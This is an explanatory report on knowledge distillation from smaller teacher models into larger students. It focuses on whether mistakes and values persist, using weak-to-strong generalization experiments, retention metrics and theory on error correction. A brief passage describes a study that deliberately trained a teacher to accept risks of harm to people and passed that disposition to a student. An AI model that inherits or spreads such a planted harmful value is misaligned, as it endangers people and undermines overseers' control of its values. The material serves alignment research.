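# Do values distilled from smaller teachers persist in larger student models?

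## What does it mean for a larger model to learn values from a smaller one?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to produce a small, cheap model that can do much of the work of a large, expensive one. But a developer who has tested a small language model and trusts its behaviour can also train a larger model on the small one's outputs. The larger model may then keep the smaller one's values, biases and mistakes, or it may correct, exaggerate or lose them.

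A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A model usually has billions of parameters, and a "larger" model has more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. If a document contains the words "The capital of France is Paris", training slightly adjusts the parameters so that "Paris" becomes more probable after the first five words. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the model on examples, such as questions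 paired with good answers, using the same next-token method. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Much of what people would call a model's values takes shape in post-training, including what it refuses and how frank it is. Developers can use distillation at either stage.

### How distillation works

Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who took credit for the user's work. In hard-label distillation, the small teacher writes an answer, such as "You should first talk to her privately", and the larger student trains on that sentence as if a person had written it. The student receives only the teacher's text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that this is practical because it doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities.

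Soft-label distillation uses those probabilities. After "You should first talk to", the teacher might give 70% to "her", 25% to "your" (as in "your manager") and 5% to everything else. The student trains to match the whole spread, so it also picks up that going to the manager was a close second. The idea goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who trained small networks on the outputs of large ones. Their illustration was an image classifier that gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far tinier chance of being a carrot. Both answers are wrong, but the ratio between them carries information about how the classifier generalises. Formally, if q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the student's, training minimises

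loss = −Σ q(v) · log p(v)

at each position in the text, and the loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text instead of the teacher, and the teacher scores each token. Suppose the student writes "Post about it online". If the student gave "Post" a probability of 30% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score for that token is log(0.01/0.30), or about −3.4, and training makes the student less likely to begin that way. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares training on teacher text to watching a grandmaster play, and the on-policy method to having a coach grade each of your own moves. Song and Zheng explain that when the score covers only the token the student wrote, a low score suppresses that token without identifying a better one. Training therefore does little to directly reinforce an alternative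 that the teacher favours but the student almost never produces, which could matter for a value that is foreign to the student.

A capable student can get worse by learning from a weaker teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and distilled it, on-policy, from its own earlier version. Its performance fell back almost exactly to the earlier level. The teacher and student were the same size, however, and the student lost a skill rather than a value.

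### Why anyone would use a smaller teacher

The simplest reason to train a larger model on a smaller one's outputs is that the smaller model needs less computation to generate them. The computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so a model with 9 billion parameters can write three solutions with the computation a 27-billion-parameter model needs for one. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared these two sizes. When both models were given the same amount of computation to generate solutions, the larger model learned more mathematics from the smaller one's solutions than from its own, because the smaller model's extra samples covered more problems and showed more ways of solving each.

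Developers also often have small models already. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2024) mentions previous-generation models and the small prototypes that developers build while settling on a design. Interest in passing on values comes from the fact that a previous-generation model may have a long record of testing and public use. If its good behaviour could be passed on to a larger model, developers would not have to instil that behaviour from scratch each time. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar practical point, that aligning GPT-4 with supervision no better than GPT-3's would already be convenient.

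A small teacher can also speed up the pretraining of a larger model, but results are mixed. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher models, describes an early attempt in which a small teacher sped up the start of training. The gain over a full run was slight, and the teacher helped larger students for a shorter period.

Rawat and colleagues explained why the timing matters. Real text is a noisy training signal because it shows only one of the many words that could reasonably have come next. The teacher's probabilities cover the alternatives, which reduces the noise but also passes on the teacher's own errors. The benefit outweighs the errors on easy text, where they are small, but not on hard text. Since neural networks tend to learn easy patterns first, the researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher for the first 36,000 of a 2.8-billion-parameter student's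 208,000 training steps, then switched to ordinary pretraining. The student outperformed a conventionally trained model of the same size with about 28% less computation. When they used the teacher for the whole run, the student averaged 44.4 across 28 benchmark tasks, against 47.3 with no teacher.

Later work found the same pattern with wider gaps in size. In *Late-to-Early Training*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) sped up training by as much as 1.6 times using a model with up to ten times fewer parameters than the student. They aligned the student's early layers with the small model's final layer, without training the student to match its outputs, and gradually phased out the alignment during training. Plain distillation from the small model again did worse than training without a teacher.

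Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, limited the teacher's influence by weight instead of by time. Their training loss was

loss = (1 − α) · loss on real text + α · loss against the teacher

with α between 0 and 1. A teacher of 0.7 billion parameters, trained on fewer tokens than the student, improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3% when α was 0.2, although the student's prediction of ordinary held-out text became slightly worse. A still less trained teacher of that size made every measure worse.

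All of these experiments measure prediction and benchmark performance. They show that a small model can usefully teach a large one, and that this works best when the small model's influence is brief or diluted. That makes sense for skills, because the student can outgrow the teacher's errors. But the same training schedule might also let the student lose the teacher's values, which is a problem for a developer who wants a trusted model's values to last.

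### Knowledge, mistakes and values

A teacher can pass on knowledge, such as the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or a mistake, such as the belief that the capital is Sydney. It can also pass on value-laden behaviour, which expresses a preference about what is good, fair or acceptable. Examples include advising a wronged colleague to talk privately before complaining and declining to write an insulting poem.

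A smaller teacher's mistakes can, at least in principle, be checked against known answers. Bansal and colleagues discarded solutions whose final answers were wrong. This filter missed solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and on competition mathematics the smaller model's rate of these was 7% higher than the larger model's. A larger student may also correct a mistake without any filter, using what it learned in pretraining. This is part of the reasoning behind weak-to-strong generalization, the finding that a strong student can outperform the weaker teacher whose labels it learned from.

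There is often no such answer key for values. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a separate "alignment teacher" for qualities, such as safety and helpfulness, that it says a program cannot easily verify. The developers relied on automatic checks, written criteria applied by a judge, and reward models (models that predict which answers people prefer) calibrated to human judgements. They also found that their principles often conflicted, as when following an instruction would be unsafe.

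So "correction" needs a standard, and for a value somebody has to choose it. Few people would say that a larger student had corrected its small teacher if the teacher advised frankness and the student drifted back to flattery, but many would if the teacher was needlessly prudish and the student became less so. The student departs from its teacher in both cases, and only people's judgement of the change differs. This is a reason to measure first how much of a trait persists and to argue separately about whether that is welcome.

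Mistakes and values can be hard to tell apart. When a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, the refusal looks like a value but probably comes from misreading the request. A larger student that understands the request might answer it and still share the teacher's reluctance to help with violence.

### Measuring what persists

Retention is the difference that a trait in the teacher makes to the student, divided by the difference it makes to the teacher:

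retention = (student of the teacher with the trait − control student) ÷ (teacher with the trait − teacher without it)

The control student gets the same training as the other student, but on outputs from a teacher without the trait. Suppose a developer gives models dilemmas between an unwelcome truth and a kind lie, and counts how often they advise telling the truth. The ordinary small teacher does so 20% of the time, and a version trained to be frank does so 60% of the time. The developer then distils each teacher into its own copy of the same larger model. The control student advises telling the truth 25% of the time, and the frank teacher's student does so 45% of the time. The teachers differ by 40 points and the students by 20, so retention is 0.5.

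Other outcomes are easy to picture if the teachers and the control student stay where they are:

| Student of the frank teacher | Retention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.25 | Reversal: the student moves the other way |
| 25% | 0 | Washing out |
| 45% | 0.5 | Partial persistence |
| 65% | 1 | Full persistence |
| 75% | 1.25 | Amplification |

With full persistence, the student scores 65%, above its teacher's 60%, because retention compares differences regardless of where each model started. Retention therefore differs from the "gap recovery rate" of Li and colleagues, which divides the student's gain in accuracy by the gap between teacher and student before training. That rate measures how close the student came to the teacher's level, so when the teacher is worse than the student, a rate of 1 means the student fell to the teacher's level.

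A control student is needed because distillation also changes a model in ways unrelated to the trait, and testing the larger model before and after would not separate those changes from the teacher's effect. Suppose the larger model advised the truth 35% of the time before distillation, 45% after learning from the frank teacher, and 25% after learning from the ordinary teacher instead. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 10 points, half the frank teacher's true effect of 20. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, met a version of this problem while studying subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data with no visible connection to it. Longer training on number sequences made their students worse at modelling language, and the control students deteriorated in much the same way without acquiring the trait. They therefore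 report transfer as the treated student's score minus its control's, which is the numerator of the retention formula. In most of their pairs, the teacher and student were the same size.

A control can also show which of two teachers affected its student. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them, then had each score the answers of a 7-billion-parameter student. The teachers here were much larger than the students. After training, the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the safe option in 28.4% of test scenarios, and the student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose it in 35.8%. A control student scored by the unaltered teacher chose it in 35.5%, so nearly all of the gap came from the harm-accepting teacher.

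Retention also has weaknesses as a measure. If the trait barely changes the teacher's behavior, the formula divides by a number near zero, and small random differences in training produce extreme values. Retention is also limited because percentages cannot exceed 100. If the control student in the invented case had already advised telling the truth 80% of the time, retention could not have exceeded 0.5, however faithfully the student learned.

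The largest gap in the evidence is the shortage of experiments in which the teacher is smaller than the student. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the teacher in distillation as usually the larger model. Burns and colleagues note that most earlier work on teachers and students did not involve a much more capable student, and Tang and Yen observe that much of the controlled evidence on the transfer of behaviour comes from identical or closely matched models. An experiment with a larger teacher can show that a value can be transferred through a given kind of data, but not how much of that value survives in a student with more capacity and firmer tendencies from its own pretraining. This report therefore notes for each result below whether the teacher was smaller than the student, the same size or larger.

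## Does a larger student copy a smaller teacher's mistakes?

Most work on whether larger students copy their teachers' mistakes goes back to experiments that Burns and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2023. They were thinking of a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, for example by judging a million lines of code that nobody can fully follow. They had no such system to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the system being supervised.

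A larger student could plausibly copy a smaller teacher's mistakes or avoid them. Training pushes the student to match the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, so a capable student might learn to reproduce the teacher's errors closely. But a large pretrained model may already have most of the ability the task requires. In that case the labels only need to indicate what the task is, and labels that are right most of the time could be enough.

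Except where noted, the teacher in every experiment in this section is smaller than the student.

### The three-step experiment

For each task, Burns and colleagues did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small base model on half of the training examples, using the correct answers, and had it label the other half. This model was the teacher.
2. They fine-tuned a large base model on the teacher's labels. This was the student.
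3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its score was the ceiling.

The base models were all from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with roughly ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

The tasks included 22 language datasets covering common sense, inference, sentiment, ethics and other subjects. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right, so that guessing would score 50%. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the two answers, which makes this a simple case of soft-label distillation.

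In the chess task, a model read the moves of a game and had to write the best next move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the student trained on another 50,000 by hard-label distillation, with only the teacher's top choice as the label for each puzzle.

To compare results across tasks, the researchers defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

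Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 75%, and the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, 90%. The student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1.

PGR and retention measure nearly opposite things. The ceiling model can serve as the control student, since it had the same kind of training without the teacher's errors. In the example, the teacher is wrong 40% of the time, the student 25% and the ceiling model 10%. The teacher's errors therefore added 15 points to the student's error rate, so retention is 15/40, or about 0.38. A high PGR means that little of the teacher's error persisted. That is good when the errors are mistakes, but it would be a bad sign for a value the developer wanted to keep.

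### How far students outperformed their teachers

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting and at almost every combination of sizes. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even when a very small teacher labelled data for a vastly larger student. PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students.

Chess showed the opposite trend. For any given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but was close to zero with the smallest teachers. So a larger student is not always better at getting past its teacher's mistakes. Training reward models gave the weakest results, with PGR usually around 10%.

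In some of the chess runs, a large student with a very small teacher solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR can hide this because it doesn't account for how good the student was before training. A student that the teacher has made worse can still outscore the teacher and have a positive PGR.

Experiments in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) show how much this matters. The paper develops a way to filter a weak teacher's labels, but it also includes students trained on unfiltered labels for comparison. The teacher was the smallest model in each of two families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday social situations. The PGR column applies Burns and colleagues' formula to these accuracies. The last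 column, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues call recovery, divides the student's improvement by the improvement that correct labels would have produced.

| Student | Teacher's score | Student before training | After teacher's labels | After correct labels | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
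| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.6 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Training on the teacher's labels gave the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student only 12% of the improvement available from correct labels. Its PGR of 0.83 is high mainly because it would have been 0.81 without any training. The Qwen3 students gained most of the improvement available from correct labels, even though their teacher was right only about half the time.

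Their chess results also differ from those of 2023. A Qwen3 teacher that solved 6.9% of the test puzzles produced a 14-billion-parameter student that solved 38.1%, close to the 39.9% that the same model reached when trained on correct solutions. PGR did not fall steadily with size in either family. The untrained models all scored zero on this test, which suggests that they first had to learn the answer format. That may explain the results, because a teacher can demonstrate the format even when its moves are bad.

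### Which errors the student copied

A student can outperform its teacher overall and still repeat many of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues checked this by counting how often the two gave the same answer. Take the earlier example, with a teacher that is right on 60 of 100 questions and a student that is right on 75, and suppose that they agree on 75. At most 60 of those shared answers can be correct, so some must be shared mistakes. With two possible answers per question, the numbers fit together in only one way:

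| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 55 | 20 |
| Student wrong | 5 | 20 |

This student has corrected half of the teacher's 40 mistakes, repeated the other half and added five of its own.

In the experiments, students agreed with their teachers at consistently high rates, often well above the teachers' accuracy, across all tasks and model sizes. Burns and colleagues concluded that students were imitating some of the teachers' errors. Agreement alone cannot show how many, though, because a student might have given the same wrong answer to a misleading question without ever seeing the teacher's labels.

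*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to separate the two cases. The researchers paired each of four open-weight teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three open-weight students of 7 to 9 billion, and used 15 of the same language tasks. If the ceiling model got a question right, the student had the ability to do so too. Of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the teacher got wrong, the student answered 71.9% correctly. If each question had two possible answers, as in the 2023 version of the tasks, the student gave the teacher's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. Copying may be more common in ordinary distillation, because these students trained with the confidence loss described below, which is meant to reduce it.

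Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed less with the teacher's errors than smaller students did. This surprised them, because the larger students were trained to match the teacher's labels and had more capacity to do so. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when training data is limited.

The amount of data matters because a student naively trained on unlimited labels should end up imitating its teacher perfectly, with a PGR of zero. The researchers saw movement in that direction when the student was much larger than the teacher. Its accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before it had gone through the data once. Overfitting usually means memorising particular examples after seeing them repeatedly. Here the student overfitted to the teacher, learning the task first and then, with more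 training, the teacher's characteristic errors. When the gap in size was small, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training.

On the language tasks, stopping each run at its most accurate point instead of at the end of training would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. But finding that point requires the correct answers, which a developer relying on a weak teacher may not have. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out questions gave only about a third of that gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to the same pattern in large distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even with a large gap in capacity.

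Larger students copy fewer of the teacher's errors, but prolonged training on the teacher's labels reduces that advantage. Longer training might help the teacher's values last, but the student would also copy more of the teacher's errors.

A student may also repeat some of its teacher's errors while its internal activity still contains the correct answer. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe on the original large model reached 72% accuracy. After the model had trained on the weak teacher's labels, a probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct answers. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to recover from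 the student's internal activity, even where its outputs repeated the teacher's mistakes.

How easily a student picks up a teacher's error also depends on the distillation method. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in on-policy distillation from a larger teacher, the usual training objective barely transmitted an error that the student almost never made, at least over a short run.

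### Letting the student disagree

If the problem is that the student imitates errors it could have avoided, one remedy is to give its own judgement some weight. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here x is a question, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and f_w(x) is the teacher's probability. CE is cross-entropy, the measure of mismatch also used in the formula for soft-label distillation. The first term is therefore ordinary distillation, which pulls the student towards the teacher.

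In the second term, f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to yes (1) or no (0). This term trains the student to be more confident in what it already predicts. The rounding cut-off adjusts so that half of the examples in each batch count as "yes", which matches the balance of answers in the data and prevents the student from learning to give the same answer to every example.

The number α sets the weight of the student's own predictions. It started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The delay gives the student time to learn from the teacher what the task is before its own predictions begin to count.

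The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended label, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. In ordinary distillation the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student towards "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident, whether or not the answer is right.

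With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With this loss, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. The improvement came mainly from the student copying fewer of the teacher's mistakes, but the student also overfitted less. In a few settings, it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with ordinary training.

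The confidence loss resembles the mixed loss that Lu and Liu used in pretraining, which also limits the teacher's weight. They found that the best weight was usually 0.2 for the weakest teachers and often 0.8 for the strongest. But their loss gives the remaining weight to real text, whereas the confidence loss gives it to the student's own predictions. This makes the confidence loss risky for passing on values. If a student tends to flatter and its teacher tends to be frank, the term for the student's own predictions would reinforce the flattery, because the formula treats the teacher's values the same way as its mistakes.

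### Attempts to repeat the results

The main finding has held up in models that anyone can download. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach Llama 3 8B, a model from a different developer. The student beat the teacher on 21 of 25 datasets, which included the ones from 2023. On the other four, all the models were almost perfect, so there was no gap to measure.

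The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. The loss outperformed ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on Burns and colleagues' charts and found that the confidence loss had made little difference there either. The large gains came when the gap in size between student and teacher was much wider.

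EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. In another method, it discarded labels that conflicted with the student's internal activity. Neither method improved results consistently. The group suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already draw out nearly all the knowledge a model of this size has about these tasks.

Other results are less favourable. Researchers at Anthropic spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary weak-to-strong training fails when the data in use differs in kind from the training data, and often leaves the student worse than its teachers. The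 tests covered images, text and human preferences.

Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might be too favourable. The students had probably seen material much like the test questions during pretraining, which would make the right answers easy to bring out. They also had no particular practice at imitating small models. A future system pretrained on huge amounts of human writing could be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes. Similarly, a new model pretrained on a lot of text written by its predecessor might reproduce that predecessor's errors more easily than the 2023 students reproduced their teachers'.

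### Why some students gain more than others

In the 2023 experiments, gains varied widely from task to task, and the researchers could not explain why. Goel and colleagues found that differences between the teacher's and student's mistakes partly explain the variation. Two models can each answer half the questions correctly but fail on entirely different ones, in which case each can learn from the other.

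Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues therefore measure agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The full version of the measure uses the models' probabilities as well as their final answers.

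Across the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the less similar a student was to its teacher before training, the more it tended to improve (r = −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Much of this relationship reflected differences in accuracy, because a teacher that is far more accurate than the untrained student also tends to differ from it. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the relationship was much weaker (r = −0.35) but still statistically significant. They note that this is a correlation, and that showing a cause would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

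The smaller teachers were weak only in a limited sense, since after training on the correct answers they averaged 79.2% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for the students at the start. After learning from the teachers, the students averaged 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

Some of the gain seems to have come from knowledge that the teacher had and the student lacked. The student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passing from teacher to student, but part of it could be chance, since a second ceiling model from a separate training run would also get some of those questions right. A student that got right every question that either its teacher or the ceiling model did would score 89.2%, so the usual ceiling is not an upper limit.

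The same study compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If similarity limits what a student can gain from its teacher, future students may learn less and be less likely to detect mistakes.

A theoretical result helps to explain why a teacher's accuracy is such a poor guide. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a teacher's error into a part that the student is able to represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot represent, which it filters out. In the simplest case:

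student's error = inherited error + A

teacher's error = inherited error + filtered error

Here A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student beats the teacher only when the filtered error is greater than A. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest errors are ones the student can represent.

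The proof applies to linear models, which are far simpler than language models, and it does not explain why Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, even though larger students can represent more and so should be able to inherit more. Being able to represent an error is evidently not enough for a student to learn it. EleutherAI's explanation is that pretraining has already made the truth the more natural pattern for the student, and a limited amount of further training does not overturn that, even though the labels fit the teacher's flawed rules of thumb better than they fit the truth.

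## Which mistakes are corrected, and are values like them?

Whether a student copies its teacher's mistakes depends less on how often the teacher is wrong than on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the student can learn. Suppose 100 similar questions all have the answer "yes", and the teacher answers "no" to 20 of them. If those 20 are scattered at random, the student cannot tell them apart from the other 80. The best it can do is answer "yes" every time, which makes it right on all 100. If the teacher instead answers "no" to the 20 longest questions, it is still right 80% of the time, but the student can learn to make the same mistakes by looking at length.

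### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues first tested this with small classifiers trained on one language model's internal activity as it read science questions. The teachers used only some of the model's internal features, and the student used all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student did little better than its teachers and agreed with them much more often than the teachers were right. The researchers then trained the student on correct answers, with enough flipped at random to match the accuracy of the teachers' labels. That student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

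They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips.

The next test used full language models, with students larger than the teacher. For each dataset, the researchers made several sets of labels with as many errors as a real small teacher's labels, but in different places. They flipped the answers to random questions, to the longest or shortest questions, to the questions the ceiling model was least confident about, or to those it was most confidently right about. Results varied widely with the type of error. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training. With errors on the longest questions, it began to learn the errors much sooner than it did when trained on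 a real teacher's labels.

A short training run therefore offers less protection against an error that follows a simple rule.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with the teacher's answer, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", where "incorrect" was the teacher's label. The student could then match its labels perfectly by repeating the opinion in the prompt, without considering the question. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 in the original experiment to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped noticeably on several tasks.

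A new model trained on much of its predecessor's writing could also easily learn to imitate it. But the test exaggerates the problem, because it includes the teacher's answer in every question, which doesn't happen when real students are trained.

### Why a student would leave a mistake out

Some mistakes are hard to copy because copying them would make the student wrong about other examples. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with a teacher that is a crude rule for judging film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled.

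The rule would mislabel "The villain is horrible, and I loved every minute". A student that only counts words can easily copy this mistake by giving weight to the two key words and ignoring the rest. But a student that represents the meaning of the whole review will represent it very similarly to "The villain is incredible, and I loved every minute", which the rule labels correctly. To match the teacher on both, this student would have to give opposite answers to two reviews with almost the same representation.

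Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a limit on the student's error. In the simplest case, the student always gives a review and its paraphrases the same answer, and it fits the teacher's labels reasonably well. Then

student's error ≤ student's disagreement with teacher + α · (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate. The number c describes how closely the correctly labelled reviews are connected to the mislabelled ones. If a large enough group contains a share p of the correctly labelled reviews, its members must have paraphrases among more than a share c·p of the mislabelled ones. When c is 0, the student could make all the teacher's errors and add its own. As c rises, the limit falls, and once it is below α the student must have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

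The researchers tested this on IMDb film reviews. Their student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained sentence model, so it was far more capable than the two-word rule. The limits in the table come from a tighter version of the formula, and the student's error is the worst of five training runs.

| True sentiment of the review | Teacher's error | c | Limit on student's error | Student's error |
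|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes about negative reviews but, on balance, none of its mistakes about positive ones. So a student can correct one kind of mistake and keep another from the same teacher. The values of c are estimates, because calculating them exactly would require checking too many groups to be practical.

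### How much of an error survives

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure correction by how far the student fails to match its teacher. They call this the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's after training. They prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

so the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit. The theorem concerns tasks with numerical answers and measures error as the average squared distance from the truth. It also assumes that:

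- the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set;
- the true function is in that set;
- the student finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's.

The set is convex when, for example, training changes only the last layer of a network, but generally not when it changes the whole network.

A two-dimensional example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the truth is at (0, 0), the teacher is at (3, 4), and the student can reach any point on the horizontal axis. The student can represent the horizontal part of the teacher's error, which has size 3, but not the vertical part, which has size 4. The teacher's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student moves to (3, 0), the closest point to the teacher that it can reach. Its misfit, the squared distance to the teacher, is 4² = 16, and its remaining squared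 error is 3² = 9, which is 25 − 16.

The student retained all of the horizontal part of the error, which it could represent (retention 1), and lost all of the vertical part, which it could not (retention 0). Nothing in this process tested whether either part was true.

The subtraction is exact here because the student can reach every point on a straight line. If the student's set has an edge, the student may stop there, and its gain can exceed the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for limited data and for cases where the truth lies slightly outside the student's set. One of the extra error terms shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

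They also found that when data is scarce, a less flexible model can learn a better representation and should then count as the stronger of the two. A larger student therefore benefits from its size only if it has learned more useful features.

Without correct answers, even a large misfit does not prove that the student has improved. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teacher gives the same labels and the student learns the same function, but the true function differs and lies outside the student's set. In one case the student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. The student drops the same part of the teacher's answers both times, but in the second case that part was correct. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, a developer who sees a student depart from its teacher on a question of value cannot tell from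 that alone whether the student has improved.

### What the student adds from its own training

The theorems above do little to explain where a student's useful features come from. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses simple mathematical models and finds three ways a student can outperform its teacher.

One case involves regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that discourages a model from fitting noise. If the teacher's penalty was too weak, its labels contain noise from its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove some of that noise. But if the teacher's penalty was ideal or too strong, the student cannot improve on the teacher this way.

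A student can still gain if pretraining has given it features that suit the task. The penalty is then weaker on the patterns that matter and stronger on the rest. If the features are close enough to the truth, the student can outperform even a teacher with an ideal penalty.

The student can also combine what it learns from the teacher with abilities the teacher never had. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The vocabulary and grammar are specific to that language but fairly easy to learn, and a small teacher can supply them. Logical reasoning is harder, but a large student may already have learned it from other material. They prove that, in their model, one step of training on the teacher's labels can give the student the easy part while it keeps the hard part. They warn that too much training on the teacher's output could make the student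 forget what it knew.

The abilities and habits a student keeps from before distillation could help or harm a value it learns from its teacher. A student might learn frankness from its teacher and use its own better judgement about when an answer is true. But it might equally keep an old habit of flattery, for the same reason that it keeps its old ability to reason.

### Do wrong predictions transfer more than right ones?

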